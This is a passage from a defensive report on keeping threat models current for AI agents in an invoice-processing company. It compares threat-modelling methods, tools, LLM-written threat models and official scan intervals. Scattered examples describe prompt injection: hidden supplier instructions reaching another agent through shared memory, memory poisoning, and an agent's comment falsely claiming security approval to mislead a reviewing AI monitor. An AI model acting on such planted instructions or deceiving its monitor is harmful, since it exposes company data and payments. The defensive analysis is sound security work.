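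Doshi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the agent's tools and had a program check every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them, and useful sequences remained possible. This method suits agents that choose their own steps, because the check includes sequences that no developer expected. But it covers only the tools in the model, so a new tool requires a new check. The results are preliminary, and they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on real agents.

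STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios that someone then has to keep current. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Each action has four unsafe versions, which makes 80, and each of those has four causes, which makes 320 scenarios.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the original STPA-Sec for leaving out security problems that are not safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality. The calendar example suggests that the later steps can deal with these breaches if the team lists disclosure as a loss at the start.

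### Whether STRIDE needs extending or replacing

Some researchers think STRIDE, the six-part checklist described earlier, only needs to be extended for AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six categories but reinterprets them, so tampering includes contaminated training data and elevation of privilege includes persuading a model to ignore its restrictions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to agents and uses AI models to find threats in diagrams. The argument for extending STRIDE is that many teams already know it and can keep their existing diagrams.

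Schneider argues that reviewing components one at a time fails for agents, because an attack can consist entirely of permitted steps. Leath and Huang add that the model decides at run time which trust boundaries to cross, so a reviewer cannot list the crossings in advance. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) and similarly conclude that sorting threats by a single feature, such as the affected component, can hide an attack's path. But most of the attack experiments they examined used single agents, so there is less evidence about long chains across several agents.

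The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schneider says that STRIDE still works for individual components, and Huang calls it a good starting point. How much of the system reviewers look at together matters more. If one diagram includes both the clerk's agent and the invoice agent, reviewers will find the danger by asking the ordinary question about tampering with the supplier register. Adding a seventh category to STRIDE would not help if the agents were on separate diagrams. The leak through note 52 supports Schneider more strongly. A careful reviewer might notice that facilities can read finance's notes, but nothing in the checklist prompts anyone to follow the price on to supplier 207.

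*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. It applies three methods from 2024 to a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. It then compares the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

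| Method | Relevant risks found, of 9 | Found prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-based method for AI services | 3 | No |
| ADMIn, organised by attacks on data, models and inputs | 4 | Yes |
| ThreatFinderAI, organised by assets | 4 | Yes |

None of the methods identified supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency, which means giving an AI system too much freedom to act. Both risks grow when agents install tools or start other agents.

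Seven of the firm's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question, though they had only read a report on the three methods, not used them. They also asked for templates, short training and a connection to their ticket system. The study covers one system, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had to judge which findings matched which risks. It did not include MAESTRO, Schneider's method or STPA-Sec, and it did not test how well a threat model still fits after the system changes. No published study seems to have tested that for any of the methods.

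### Which changes force a revision

None of the six methods requires a revision when another attachment reader starts from the approved definition. They differ when something else changes.

| Method | The invoice agent gets a new tool | Another agent may edit the register | The provider updates the model | Researchers publish a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat templates | Revise the invoice agent's template | Revise the other agent's template | Recheck assumptions about the model | Add it to the affected templates |
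| Permitted limits | Revise if the tool adds a permission | Revise | No change | Revise if it defeats a control |
| Assets | Update what attackers can do | Update, if the register is on the list | Recheck assumptions about the provider | Compare it with the footprint |
| Layers | Review layer 7 and the tool's own layer | Review layers 2 and 7 | Review layer 1 | Add it to its layer |
| Scenarios | Look for new steps | Add a route to the attack tree | Retest controls that rely on the model | Write a new scenario |
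| STPA-Sec | Add control actions | Add a controller | Recheck the causes | Recheck the causes |

The invoice company would probably do best to use templates and permitted limits for all its agents, because software can check both whenever an agent starts. It could keep attack scenarios and STPA-Sec, which take people more time, for actions that move money or change bank details. Templates alone would not be enough. When the clerk's agent gains the right to edit the register, the invoice agent loses its main defence against forged invoices, but its template stays the same.

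## Turning recorded changes into threat-model updates

A program that checked only the changed part would update the entry for the clerk's agent but leave the invoice agent's threat model with the outdated conclusion that a forged invoice cannot redirect a payment. A team therefore has to trace each change to the earlier conclusions that depended on what changed.

### From a change to a decision

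Software can do most of this tracing if the team keeps its inventory as a graph:

```
changes = compare(last_reviewed_graph, current_graph)

for each group of related changes:
    affected  = the changed parts, plus every part whose
                permissions or incoming data they alter
    crossings = new data flows across trust boundaries
    threats   = results of run_rules(affected, crossings)
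                that the threat model does not yet contain
                + old threats whose assumptions no longer hold

    if there are no threats, and every new part fits
            a reviewed template:
        outcome = "record only"
    else if there are threats, and each has an approved
            control that passes its test:
        outcome = "automatic control"
    else:
        outcome = "human review"
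        block the new permissions until someone decides

    save(group, threats, outcome, reason, facts relied on,
         rule version, who decided, date)
```

The program compares the current graph with the one a person last reviewed. If it used yesterday's graph instead, small changes made over ten days could each pass as harmless even if their combined effect was not. The program also groups related changes because a new tool usually comes with a credential and several data flows, and a reviewer needs to see them together.

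The program finds the affected parts by following the edges outward from each change, as it does when it works out effective permissions. It then applies rules, which are patterns to look for in the graph. One rule might be "an agent that reads text from outsiders can write to a store, and another agent reads that store and can email outsiders".

The program also has to recheck old threats. The invoice agent's first reviewer wrote down the facts the answers depended on, for example that no agent credential can release a payment and that the agent cannot start other agents. If the team stores each fact as a query, the program can reopen every threat whose answer relied on a fact that has changed.

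A person reviews any new component that fits no template, even if the rules find no threat, because the rules may not cover that kind of component.

An automatic control can even suspend the agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes this when a provider releases a new version of the agent's model, because the customer's own change process would not otherwise detect the release. The company then discards its record of the agent's normal behaviour, retests the agent and reinstates it only if it passes. At the invoice company, the suspension would delay 400 invoices a day. The company would do better to keep its model version pinned and test the next one before switching.

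### Three changes to the invoice agent

Suppose the process runs on a day with three changes. An attachment reader starts. The invoice agent, which the company now allows to save and run short scripts in a workspace, writes a converter for a supplier's old spreadsheet files. The finance department asks to connect the invoice agent to the shared memory that the facilities department's delivery agent reads.

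| Step | Attachment reader | File converter | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | A sub-agent with only the mailbox tool | A script that the agent can edit and run | Permission for the agent to write notes |
| Also affected | The invoice agent, which receives three fields | The invoice agent, which receives the converted text | The delivery agent and the suppliers it emails |
| New boundary crossing | None beyond its template | Supplier's file to script | Finance to facilities, then company to other suppliers |
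| New threats | None | A hostile file takes over the script, or the script sends invoices elsewhere | Prices leak to a competitor, or a hidden instruction reaches the delivery agent |
| Outcome | Record only | Automatic control | Human review |

The attachment reader gets the lightest check because people have already reviewed its definition. They reviewed it when the company first proposed it, because it contradicted the recorded fact that the invoice agent cannot start other agents. Now the program only checks that each new reader fits the template.

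The converter fits the template for unreviewed scripts, which assumes that a script is hostile. The approved control is a container with no network access and no credentials, which receives one file and returns text. Before the script runs, the program tries to contact an outside address from inside the container. If the attempt succeeds, the control has failed and the program sends the converter to a person. The program also saves the script's hash, so any later edit counts as a new change. The converter could still return a wrong amount, but the threat model already covers that risk through the open-order check and the approver.

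No approved control covers the shared memory. The program blocks the write permission and asks the owners of both agents, since the finance manager may not know what the delivery agent does with notes. They might save this decision:

```
change:      invoice agent may write to the shared memory
threats:     one supplier's prices reach another supplier;
             hidden instructions reach the delivery agent
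decision:    refused; finance gets a memory of its own
reason:      facilities needs loading instructions, not prices
relies on:   only finance's agents can read finance's memory
rules:       version 14
decided by:  finance manager and facilities manager, 3 December
```

The "relies on" line is the most useful part later. If someone gives a facilities agent access to finance's memory, the program can reopen the decision and show the new reviewer why the managers made it. Without that reason, the reviewer might think the memories were separate by accident and merge them.

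Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole process, but tools exist for most of the steps, and researchers have tested some of them.

### Threat models kept as code

A threat model in a slide deck is hard for a program to compare with last month's version. Several free tools keep it in a text file instead, so that version control records who changed it and when. With *pytm*, a team describes its system in a Python file, and the program generates a data-flow diagram, a sequence diagram and a list of relevant threats. Part of the invoice company's file might look like this:

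```
finance = Boundary("Finance")
facilities = Boundary("Facilities")

invoice_agent = Process("Invoice agent")
invoice_agent.inBoundary = finance
delivery_agent = Process("Delivery agent")
delivery_agent.inBoundary = facilities
memory = Datastore("Shared memory")

Dataflow(memory, delivery_agent, "Search results")
Dataflow(invoice_agent, memory, "Supplier notes")
```

The last line is the entire proposed change, and a colleague can comment on it before anyone approves it. According to the *pytm* page in OWASP's developer guide, the threats are in a separate file that several projects can share, so one new rule for shared memories could serve every team.

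Threagile, another open-source tool, reads a description of the system from a structured text file, applies risk rules and draws the diagram. The file can also record whether the team has accepted or fixed each risk, with a justification and the name of the person who checked it.

OWASP Threat Dragon starts from a drawing. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi et al., 2026) describes it as suggesting standard STRIDE threats based on each element's type and the trust boundaries that data crosses, and leaving the underlying reasoning to people. Threat Dragon also saves drawings as text files, but these include the position of every shape, so moving a circle shows up as a change even when the system is the same.

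All these files go out of date if nobody edits them. A company with an inventory graph can have a program regenerate the list of parts and flows from the graph. The company should then keep its decisions in a separate file, or the next automatic update may erase them.

### Threat checks in the build pipeline

Leath and Huang derive the threat model from the agent's source code. Their article for the Cloud Security Alliance describes Leath's scanner, TITO, which sorts threats by MAESTRO's layers. TITO runs on every pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main version. It builds a threat model for the code before and after the change and posts only the differences as a comment. A team can set it to block any change that adds a high-severity threat.

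Reporting only the differences is almost necessary. Leath and Huang write that every agent with tool access has critical findings, so their first setup, a full scan that rejects code with critical findings, would presumably reject every change to such an agent. They also report that TITO produced 204 recommendations for a moderately complex agent, and few programmers would reread a list that long. The drawback is that the comments omit old threats, so someone has to track those elsewhere.

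Leath and Huang report that teams add permission checks earlier once they see these comments, but they give no figures. The method also depends on changes arriving as code in pull requests. At the invoice company, starting an attachment reader or saving a script in the agent's workspace doesn't involve one. A programmer might connect the shared memory through a pull request, and TITO could then flag the new store. But the delivery agent's code is probably in another team's repository, so the comment would not show who reads the notes. Leath and Huang plan to add run-time information and a warning when a threat model has gone stale.

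### Diagrams extracted from source code

Simon Schneider and Scandariato (2023), in *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java*, measured how accurately a program can draw the diagram. Microservices are small programs that together form one application. The paper's tool, Code2DFD, reads the list of services from build and configuration files, then searches the code for commands with a known meaning, such as one that starts a login server. It follows names chosen by developers through the code, and it links every element of the diagram to the lines that prove it exists.

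The researchers developed the tool on seven open-source applications and tested it on ten others. Precision is the share of reported elements that are real, and recall is the share of real elements that the tool reports.

| Elements | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93% | 85% |
| Services, databases, outside parties and data flows | 96% | 89% |
| Security notes, such as "encrypted" | 88% | 75% |

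The tool took four seconds on average, so a company could run it after every change. It found all 70 services in the test applications but only 152 of the 181 data flows. The missed flows matter because people also easily overlook a new flow between old parts. If new flows are like those in the test, the tool has a 16% chance of missing each one, and about a 58% chance (1 − 0.84^5) of missing at least one in a release with five new flows.

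These results probably do not carry over to agents, because the tool relies on the fixed commands of one popular Java framework, while an agent's model determines many of the agent's routes as it runs. In addition, one researcher drew the reference diagrams by hand, and three others checked only about a tenth of the elements.

*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such diagrams help people. In two weekly sessions, 24 master's students answered six questions about an application's security. Each student had a diagram in one session and only the code and a short description in the other, with a different application each time.

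Students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a rise of 41% that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0025). They took about the same time either way. The diagram helped most when they had to list a service's outgoing connections, where the average score doubled. It did not help them point to the right lines of code as evidence. Students who often used the links from the diagram to the code did far better at that, but they chose whether to use the links, so they may have been the more careful students.

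The questions were about facts, such as a port number or whether a connection was encrypted, not about threats. The experiment also did not include an outdated diagram, so it supports having an accurate diagram but does not show how much harm an outdated one does.

### Threat models written by language models

A language model can read a diagram and write threats that no fixed rule describes. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their tool ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. They gave both tools diagrams of two deliberately flawed applications, and an expert judged which flaws the resulting threats covered.

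| Tool | AzureGoat, 7 flaws | VulnBank, 63 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rules | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA with the diagram | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA with some project documents | Not needed | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA with more documents | Not needed | 52 |
| The last two results combined | Not needed | 58 |

More documents did not always help, but two results combined included flaws that one or the other had missed. The language model's main advantage was on newer kinds of threat. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA setups found all ten. Even the combined result missed five flaws in a small banking application.

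Earlier comparisons with human experts were less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models from six tools for two systems with biometric login. The tools did badly compared with people, especially on threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs suggested some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their results lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

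Scores also depend on how finely a test divides threats into categories. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 cloud designs. The best recall was about 99% for STRIDE, 90% for OWASP's ten main web risks and 50% for ATT&CK, MITRE's detailed catalogue of attack techniques. STRIDE has only six categories, so a model that lists all of them can probably score well without describing any specific threat. Most of these tests used older, less capable models, so current models probably miss fewer threats.

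Much less is known about invented threats. Recall does not fall when a model adds them. Adamov and colleagues use a language model to remove invented threats, and they count the rest as valid. They leave measuring precision to a later paper. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) describes answers with made-up STRIDE categories and explanations that contradicted the chosen label. Such errors can lead a company to pay for a needless defence or leave out a necessary one, as *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) notes.

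A threat description can also be useless even when the threat is real. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues) describes a tool that listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a defence. The paper suggests that a useful description identifies the design flaw, explains why it matters and fits the particular system. "A supplier can put instructions in the invoice agent's notes that the delivery agent later follows" meets these criteria, unlike "An attacker could tamper with the memory".

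Leo and colleagues at Amazon built checks against some of these errors. Their system turns source code into attack trees, and ordinary code rejects any threat that does not refer to a component found in the scan. A company could check threats against its inventory graph in the same way, but it should briefly review the rejected ones, because an unknown database mentioned by the model may be real and missing from the inventory.

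The system also pauses three times for human input. At the last pause, a person says whether each threat makes sense, whether its priority is right, whether it is a false alarm and what is missing. Asking what is missing is valuable because people who only approve or delete entries rarely think of new ones.

None of these evaluations tested updating an existing threat model. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) included keeping the threat model current throughout development among its original aims, but the later comparison used fixed designs. A more relevant test would give a model an old threat model and one change, then count how many outdated conclusions it corrected and how many sound ones it wrongly changed.

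### New threats to an unchanged system

A threat model can become outdated even when nothing in the system changes. When researchers published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, a company using Copilot didn't need to change its system diagram, but its security team probably learned only then that this kind of attack was possible.

Most teams learn of such attacks through public catalogues. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. OWASP publishes lists of threats to agents, including tool misuse, privilege compromise, intent breaking and impersonation (*ASTRA*, 2025). OWASP's December 2025 top ten for agent applications also includes the poisoning of an agent's memory.

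An old catalogue leaves gaps that are hard to see. In the VulnBank test, Microsoft's tool found none of the flaws in the AI assistant, but its users might well have trusted it because it found every flaw in session management.

A company can handle a new catalogue version much like a change to the graph:

1. Compare it with the version on file, and set aside entries that only have a new name or number.
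2. Write each new entry as a pattern of nodes and edges.
3. Search the whole current graph for the pattern, including parts that have not changed for years.
4. Send each match through the same sorting as any other change.

Suppose the new entry is memory poisoning, and the team searches for any agent that reads outsiders' text, writes to a store and reads that store in a later run. The search finds finance's own memory, which the two managers created to keep prices away from facilities. This stopped the leak, but a hidden instruction in Monday's invoice could still influence how the agent handles Tuesday's. The saved rule version shows that the managers made their decision before the entry existed. Finance might now let the agent store only fixed fields, such as the number of part-bills, instead of free text.

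One entry can apply to many parts of the threat model. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) notes that an attacker can inject instructions by compromising either a data flow or an outside source of knowledge. A new injection technique may therefore affect every data flow that brings in outside text.

Matching catalogue entries to the company's existing threats is one of the weaker uses of language models. Leo and colleagues tested their system on seven applications, and a panel of models accepted only 29% of its matches between attack steps and catalogue techniques. Asking a language model directly raised the share to 63%. A person should therefore write the pattern for each new entry, which is a small job because one pattern serves the whole graph.

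### Too many alerts

The process fails if reviewers stop reading. Leo and colleagues' system produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. If a company repeated the analysis for 40 agents and got similar numbers, its reviewers would have 480 threats and 9,600 attack steps to read.

False alarms are a bigger problem than volume alone, because dangerous changes are rare. Suppose a company has 500 groups of changes a week, five of which are dangerous, and its rules flag 90% of the dangerous groups and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, the rules would flag 54 groups a week, and about 50 of those would be harmless.

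| Harmless groups flagged | Total flagged per week | Share that is dangerous | Work at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 1 in 12 | 27 hours |
| 2% | 14 | Almost 1 in 3 | 7 hours |

A reviewer who has just read eleven harmless cases may skim the twelfth. Cutting false alarms to 2% saves 20 hours a week and makes reviewers more likely to read each case properly.

Language models may make this worse if they sort the changes. In *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), every model overstated severity more often than it understated it when ranking software flaws. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports a similar bias towards suspicion in models that searched logs for signs of attack. Both papers tested related tasks rather than threat modelling, but there is little reason to expect the opposite bias in threat modelling.

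A severity score is a poor way to decide which changes a person sees. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol through which agents make payments, scores 48 threats with this formula:

> score = (CVSS + agent factors) / 2 × 0.97

CVSS is a standard severity score for software flaws, from 0 to 10. The second number adds up ten agent factors, such as tool use and memory, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The 0.97 applies because the attacks have been demonstrated but not yet seen in real use. The threat of an attacker reusing a customer's signed authorisation scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can use the authorisation at once, both below the threshold of 7.0 for "high". No one factor can add more than about 0.5 points, so giving an agent a memory could be an important change and hardly move the score. The score is more useful for deciding which flagged changes to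 read first.

The company can use its saved decisions to reduce false alarms. If a rule has sent 50 changes to a person and all 50 passed without conditions, the team should narrow the rule or find a control that software can apply. The company also needs to check a random sample of the "record only" changes for any that should have gone to a person. If a reviewer checks 60 and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5% (roughly three divided by the sample size), but a sample that small could easily miss one dangerous change among thousands.

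### AI that reviews changes made by AI

When agents write scripts faster than people can read them, companies will want another AI model to read the scripts for them, and there is a reasonable case for this. Adamov and colleagues' results suggest that a model finds AI-related threats that older rules miss, and several models may do better than one. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that models discussing a system as a group identified privacy threats more accurately and completely than a single model.

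The reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of the dangerous changes, both will miss only one in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they always miss the same ones. Using a model from another provider probably helps, though models that learned from similar text may still miss the same things. Leo and colleagues cite evidence that models judge leniently and favour their own output.

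The reviewing model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since it reads what the other agent wrote. A supplier's hidden instruction might lead the invoice agent to write, in a comment in its converter, that the security team has approved the script. If the reviewing model relied on that comment, it would approve the script too. It is safer to give the reviewing model the permissions and data flows from the graph, and to treat the agent's own explanations as untrusted.

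Leo and colleagues limit leniency by adding a checking model that can only lower another model's score. A company could sort changes in a similar way, letting the reviewing model move a change from "record only" to "human review" but not the reverse. An attacker who deceived the model could then stop it from adding a warning, but could not cancel one raised by the fixed rules. This would cause more false alarms, so the company might use the model only for changes that involve money or outside recipients.

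If the reviewing model runs as an agent, it needs its own inventory entry and threat model. It reads hostile scripts and a map of the company's weak points, so it should have no way to send data outside the company. It should be able to add cases to the review queue but not edit the graph, because a script that took control of the model could otherwise delete its own entry from the graph.

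## How often to scan and review

A program can sort a change only after a scan or log has picked it up, and reviewers reconsider an old conclusion only when something prompts them to. How much a company misses therefore depends partly on how often it scans and reviews, and simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate of the amount.

### What a scan interval catches

Suppose a company scans its machines at a fixed interval T, and agents start at random moments and run for an average time W. A scan catches an agent only if the agent is still running when the scan takes place. If a running agent is equally likely to stop in any minute, however long it has already run, the chance that it runs for longer than a time u is e^(−u/W), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this over every possible starting moment between two scans gives:

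> chance of catching an agent = (W / T) × (1 − e^(−T/W))

For agents that run for 20 minutes on average, the results are:

| Time between scans | Agents caught |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 32% |
| 1 day | 1.4% |
| 1 week | 0.2% |

To catch 90% of these agents, the company would have to scan about every four minutes. At that frequency, it would probably be easier to log each agent when it starts.

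The spread of running times hardly matters when the interval between scans is long. If every agent ran for exactly 20 minutes, an hourly scan would catch 33% instead of 32%. Starting times matter much more. If all invoices arrive during office hours and the scan always runs at two in the morning, it will never catch an attachment reader, so the company should vary the time of its scans. The formula also assumes that a scan recognises every agent that is running. Canale and Soulis's tests of their detector give little reason to expect this.

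Agents that run repeatedly are easier to find. If an agent runs once a day for about 20 minutes, a daily scan at a random time has a 34% chance of catching it at least once in 30 days, and a 99% chance within a year. Daily scans can eventually find most agent definitions in regular use, but they are very unlikely to catch an agent that runs only once.

### How long a record stays correct

Search engines have a similar problem, because they keep copies of web pages and have to revisit each page to see whether it has changed. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, define freshness as the share of copies that match the originals. If a record changes at random, m times a month on average, and someone checks and corrects it every T months, then:

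> share of the time that the record is correct = (1 − e^(−mT)) / (mT)

This is the scan formula with 1/m, the average time between changes, in place of W. A record that changes about once a month is correct 32% of the time with quarterly checks and 89% with weekly ones. Monthly checks give only 63%, because a change that comes just after a check goes unrecorded for almost a month.

Cho and Garcia-Molina also measure how long a copy has been out of date, counting a correct copy as zero. Their formula gives an average for the record that changes monthly of about 25 days with quarterly checks and 6 hours with weekly checks.

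A threat model usually depends on several records. The invoice agent's might depend on 20, including its tool list, the rights of each credential and the list of who can edit the supplier register. Suppose each record changes about once a month. If the company checks all 20 together once a week, they are all correct at the same time only 21% of the time. If it spreads the checks over the week, the share falls to about 10%, because the records are never all freshly checked at once. To keep all 20 correct 80% of the time, the company would have to check them together about every 17 hours, which is realistic only if software does the checking.

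These results assume that changes are random and independent, and that each check is instant and finds every error. Cho and Garcia-Molina visited about 720,000 web pages daily for four months in 1999 and found that the assumption of random change fitted well. Agent records may not fit as well. One software release can change ten records at once, in which case the 21% is too low. Change is also uneven, as Bharti found in the public MCP registry.

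Cho and Garcia-Molina show that checking records in proportion to how often they change always keeps fewer of them correct than checking every record equally often. In their simplest example, one item changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and there is time for one check a day. Checking the slower item keeps it correct for an extra quarter of a day on average, while checking the faster one adds only 1/36 of a day because it soon changes again.

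A security team must keep track of fast-changing records, especially those that concern payments, but it doesn't have to rely on scheduled checks. For example, it can pin a tool's version or have software check each change as it happens. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that researchers began weighting web pages by importance in 2003. The equivalent for agents is to most often check the records whose errors could cause the greatest losses.

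### Official intervals

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* sets the clearest official interval for discovery. It requires US civilian federal agencies to run automated discovery every 7 days, start a scan for known flaws every 14 days, and be able to start an extra search within 72 hours of a request from CISA. It still seems to be in force. ExecutiveGov reports that Directive 26-04 revoked two older directives in June 2026, but CISA (2026) lists 19-02 and 22-01, not 23-01, as the directives that 26-04 builds on.

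Directive 23-01 would miss most of the invoice company's agents because it covers devices with a network address and excludes containers and software that a supplier runs. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks* adds that the directive does not address software or configuration management. An agency could comply by listing an employee's laptop without listing the agents on it. Directive 26-04 replaces the fixed interval with continuous identification only for assets that outsiders can reach, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

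FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has more detailed rules. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. It sets different intervals for four classes of certification, and shorter ones for resources that are likely to drift from their recorded state. Most of the intervals are recommendations, but providers must check resources that are not machine-based, which presumably include written procedures, at least every three months.

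FedRAMP also treats an out-of-date statement in a provider's security record as a vulnerability, which the provider has to find and fix like any other. For example, a threat model would have a vulnerability if it still included the statement "the invoice agent cannot start other agents" after that agent had gained the ability to do so. Under FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), providers should be able to generate a real-time inventory automatically whenever they need one, with no set interval. This departs from FedRAMP's earlier "continuous monitoring", which FedRAMP itself criticised as little more than periodic scanning, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

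Two widely used private standards combine fixed intervals with reviews after changes. Version 8.1 of the CIS Controls, which the non-profit Center for Internet Security published in 2024, calls for running an active discovery tool daily and reviewing the inventory twice a year. PCI DSS 4.0.1, the 2024 standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires vulnerability scans every three months. Companies must also confirm every year, and after any significant change, which systems and data flows the standard covers.

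The table shows how often a record that changes once a month would be correct at each interval. Many of these official checks look for software flaws, so the percentages apply only if the company also uses them to correct its records.

| Interval | Where it appears | Record correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | CIS discovery tool; FedRAMP class D, samples of similar machines | 98% |
| 7 days | CISA discovery; FedRAMP class D, likely to drift | 89% |
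| 14 days | CISA flaw scans; FedRAMP class C, likely to drift | 80% |
| 1 month | FedRAMP class B, likely to drift; classes C and D, other resources | 63% |
| 3 months | PCI DSS flaw scans; FedRAMP class A, likely to drift | 32% |
| 6 months | CIS inventory review; FedRAMP classes A and B, other resources | 17% |
| 12 months | PCI DSS confirmation of scope | 8% |

The main European standard for AI security does not specify how often to scan or review. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, grew out of the UK government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. ETSI, the European standards body that published it, says only that threat modelling should include "regular reviews and updates". The standard is firmer about changes, and developers and operators must address the risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting, at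 any stage of the system's life. They must also keep an inventory that includes the connections between assets. However, ETSI's definition of threat modelling mentions only the design and development phases.

None of these documents was written with agents in mind, although ETSI's is about AI. The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is about agents but sets no interval, so a company that wants one has to take it from rules for other systems or work out its own. FedRAMP's category of resources that are likely to drift is probably the best starting point, since an agent that can write scripts or start other agents belongs in it.

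### Calendar reviews and review triggers

A review trigger is a kind of change that requires someone to look at the threat model again. Calendar reviews happen equally often in quiet and busy quarters, while triggers direct people's time to the changes. Caches, which are temporary copies of data, present a similar problem. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed expiry times cannot practically keep copies fresh enough for real-time applications, and proposes an adaptive policy.

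If triggers catch 90% of changes and someone corrects the records at once, only the other 10% wait for the next scheduled check. The effective rate of change falls to a tenth. According to the freshness formula, all 20 of the invoice agent's records are then correct 80% of the time with weekly checks, instead of 21%.

Delays can cancel much of this gain. If each of the 18 changes that the triggers catch in a month is live for a day before someone decides on it, the share falls from 80% to about 44%. The company can avoid this by blocking each change until someone has decided on it, so that the running system still matches the reviewed one, but it can't block changes that a supplier makes.

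A good trigger is an event that software can detect and that points to a limited part of the threat model. These would suit the invoice company:

| Trigger | Where the signal comes from | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains a tool, a credential or access to a data store | Inventory graph | The agent, and every agent that reads what it writes |
| A tool's definition, package or host address changes | Saved hashes and addresses | Every agent that uses the tool |
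| Data crosses a trust boundary by a new route | Traces and network records | The systems on both sides |
| Someone changes an agent's instructions or model | Agent definition and provider's notices | Controls that rely on the model's behaviour |
| Someone removes a human approval or raises a limit | Settings of the tool or payment system | Every threat that the approval or limit was there to stop |
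| Discovery finds an unregistered agent | Reconciliation | How it got access, and which data it has changed |
| A supplier adds an AI feature | Release notes and settings | Data flows through that product |
| An agent's owner leaves or changes jobs | Personnel records | Whether anyone still needs the agent |
| Researchers publish a new attack technique | Public catalogues | Every part of the graph that matches it |
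| A control fails a test, or an incident occurs | Test results and incident reports | Every conclusion that relied on the control |
| A source of discovery data stops reporting | Monitoring of the discovery software | Everything that source covered |

"Any significant change" is a poor trigger on its own because people will disagree about what is significant, and a programmer with a deadline has a reason to call a change minor. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) reduces such disagreement by listing specific types of change, each with its own rules, and having the provider check for them in a fixed order. A change that affects the class of certification needs a new assessment. Otherwise, the provider checks whether the change is routine and recurring, then whether it is transformative, and treats any other change as adaptive.

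The invoice company could use similar questions. Starting another attachment reader would be routine. Letting the invoice agent release payments without the approver would be transformative, and giving it a currency converter would probably fall in between. The company could also require a review after, say, 20 changes that software recorded without involving a person, in case their combined effect is important.

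### Why a full review is still necessary

Triggers detect changes, so they can't reveal a mistake that was in the record from the beginning. If nobody recorded that the purchasing clerk's agent can edit the supplier register, and discovery can't detect the connection, no change to the graph will expose the omission.

Some important changes also leave the graph as it was. The approver might have had 400 drafts a day to check when the company wrote its threat model, and 900 a day one year later. No agent, tool or permission has changed, but the approver now has less than half as much time for each draft. Similarly, managers who accepted a risk when open orders totalled €600,000 should reconsider it if the total has reached €3 million.

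The triggers may also stop working. If a platform renames a log field, for example, a rule that relies on it may never match again, and people could mistake the lack of alerts for a sign that nothing is wrong. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their detection process as vulnerabilities, but someone first has to notice the failure.

In a full review, the team should collect fresh evidence before looking at the old diagram, because reviewers who start with the diagram tend to see what they expect. They could follow five real invoices from the mailbox to the bank and list every system, agent and person involved. They then compare the list with the threat model and, for each difference, identify which trigger should have reported it. It helps if at least one reviewer did not approve the original design. Few people ask for less access, so a full review is also a good time to remove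 unused permissions.

### A sample schedule by level of risk

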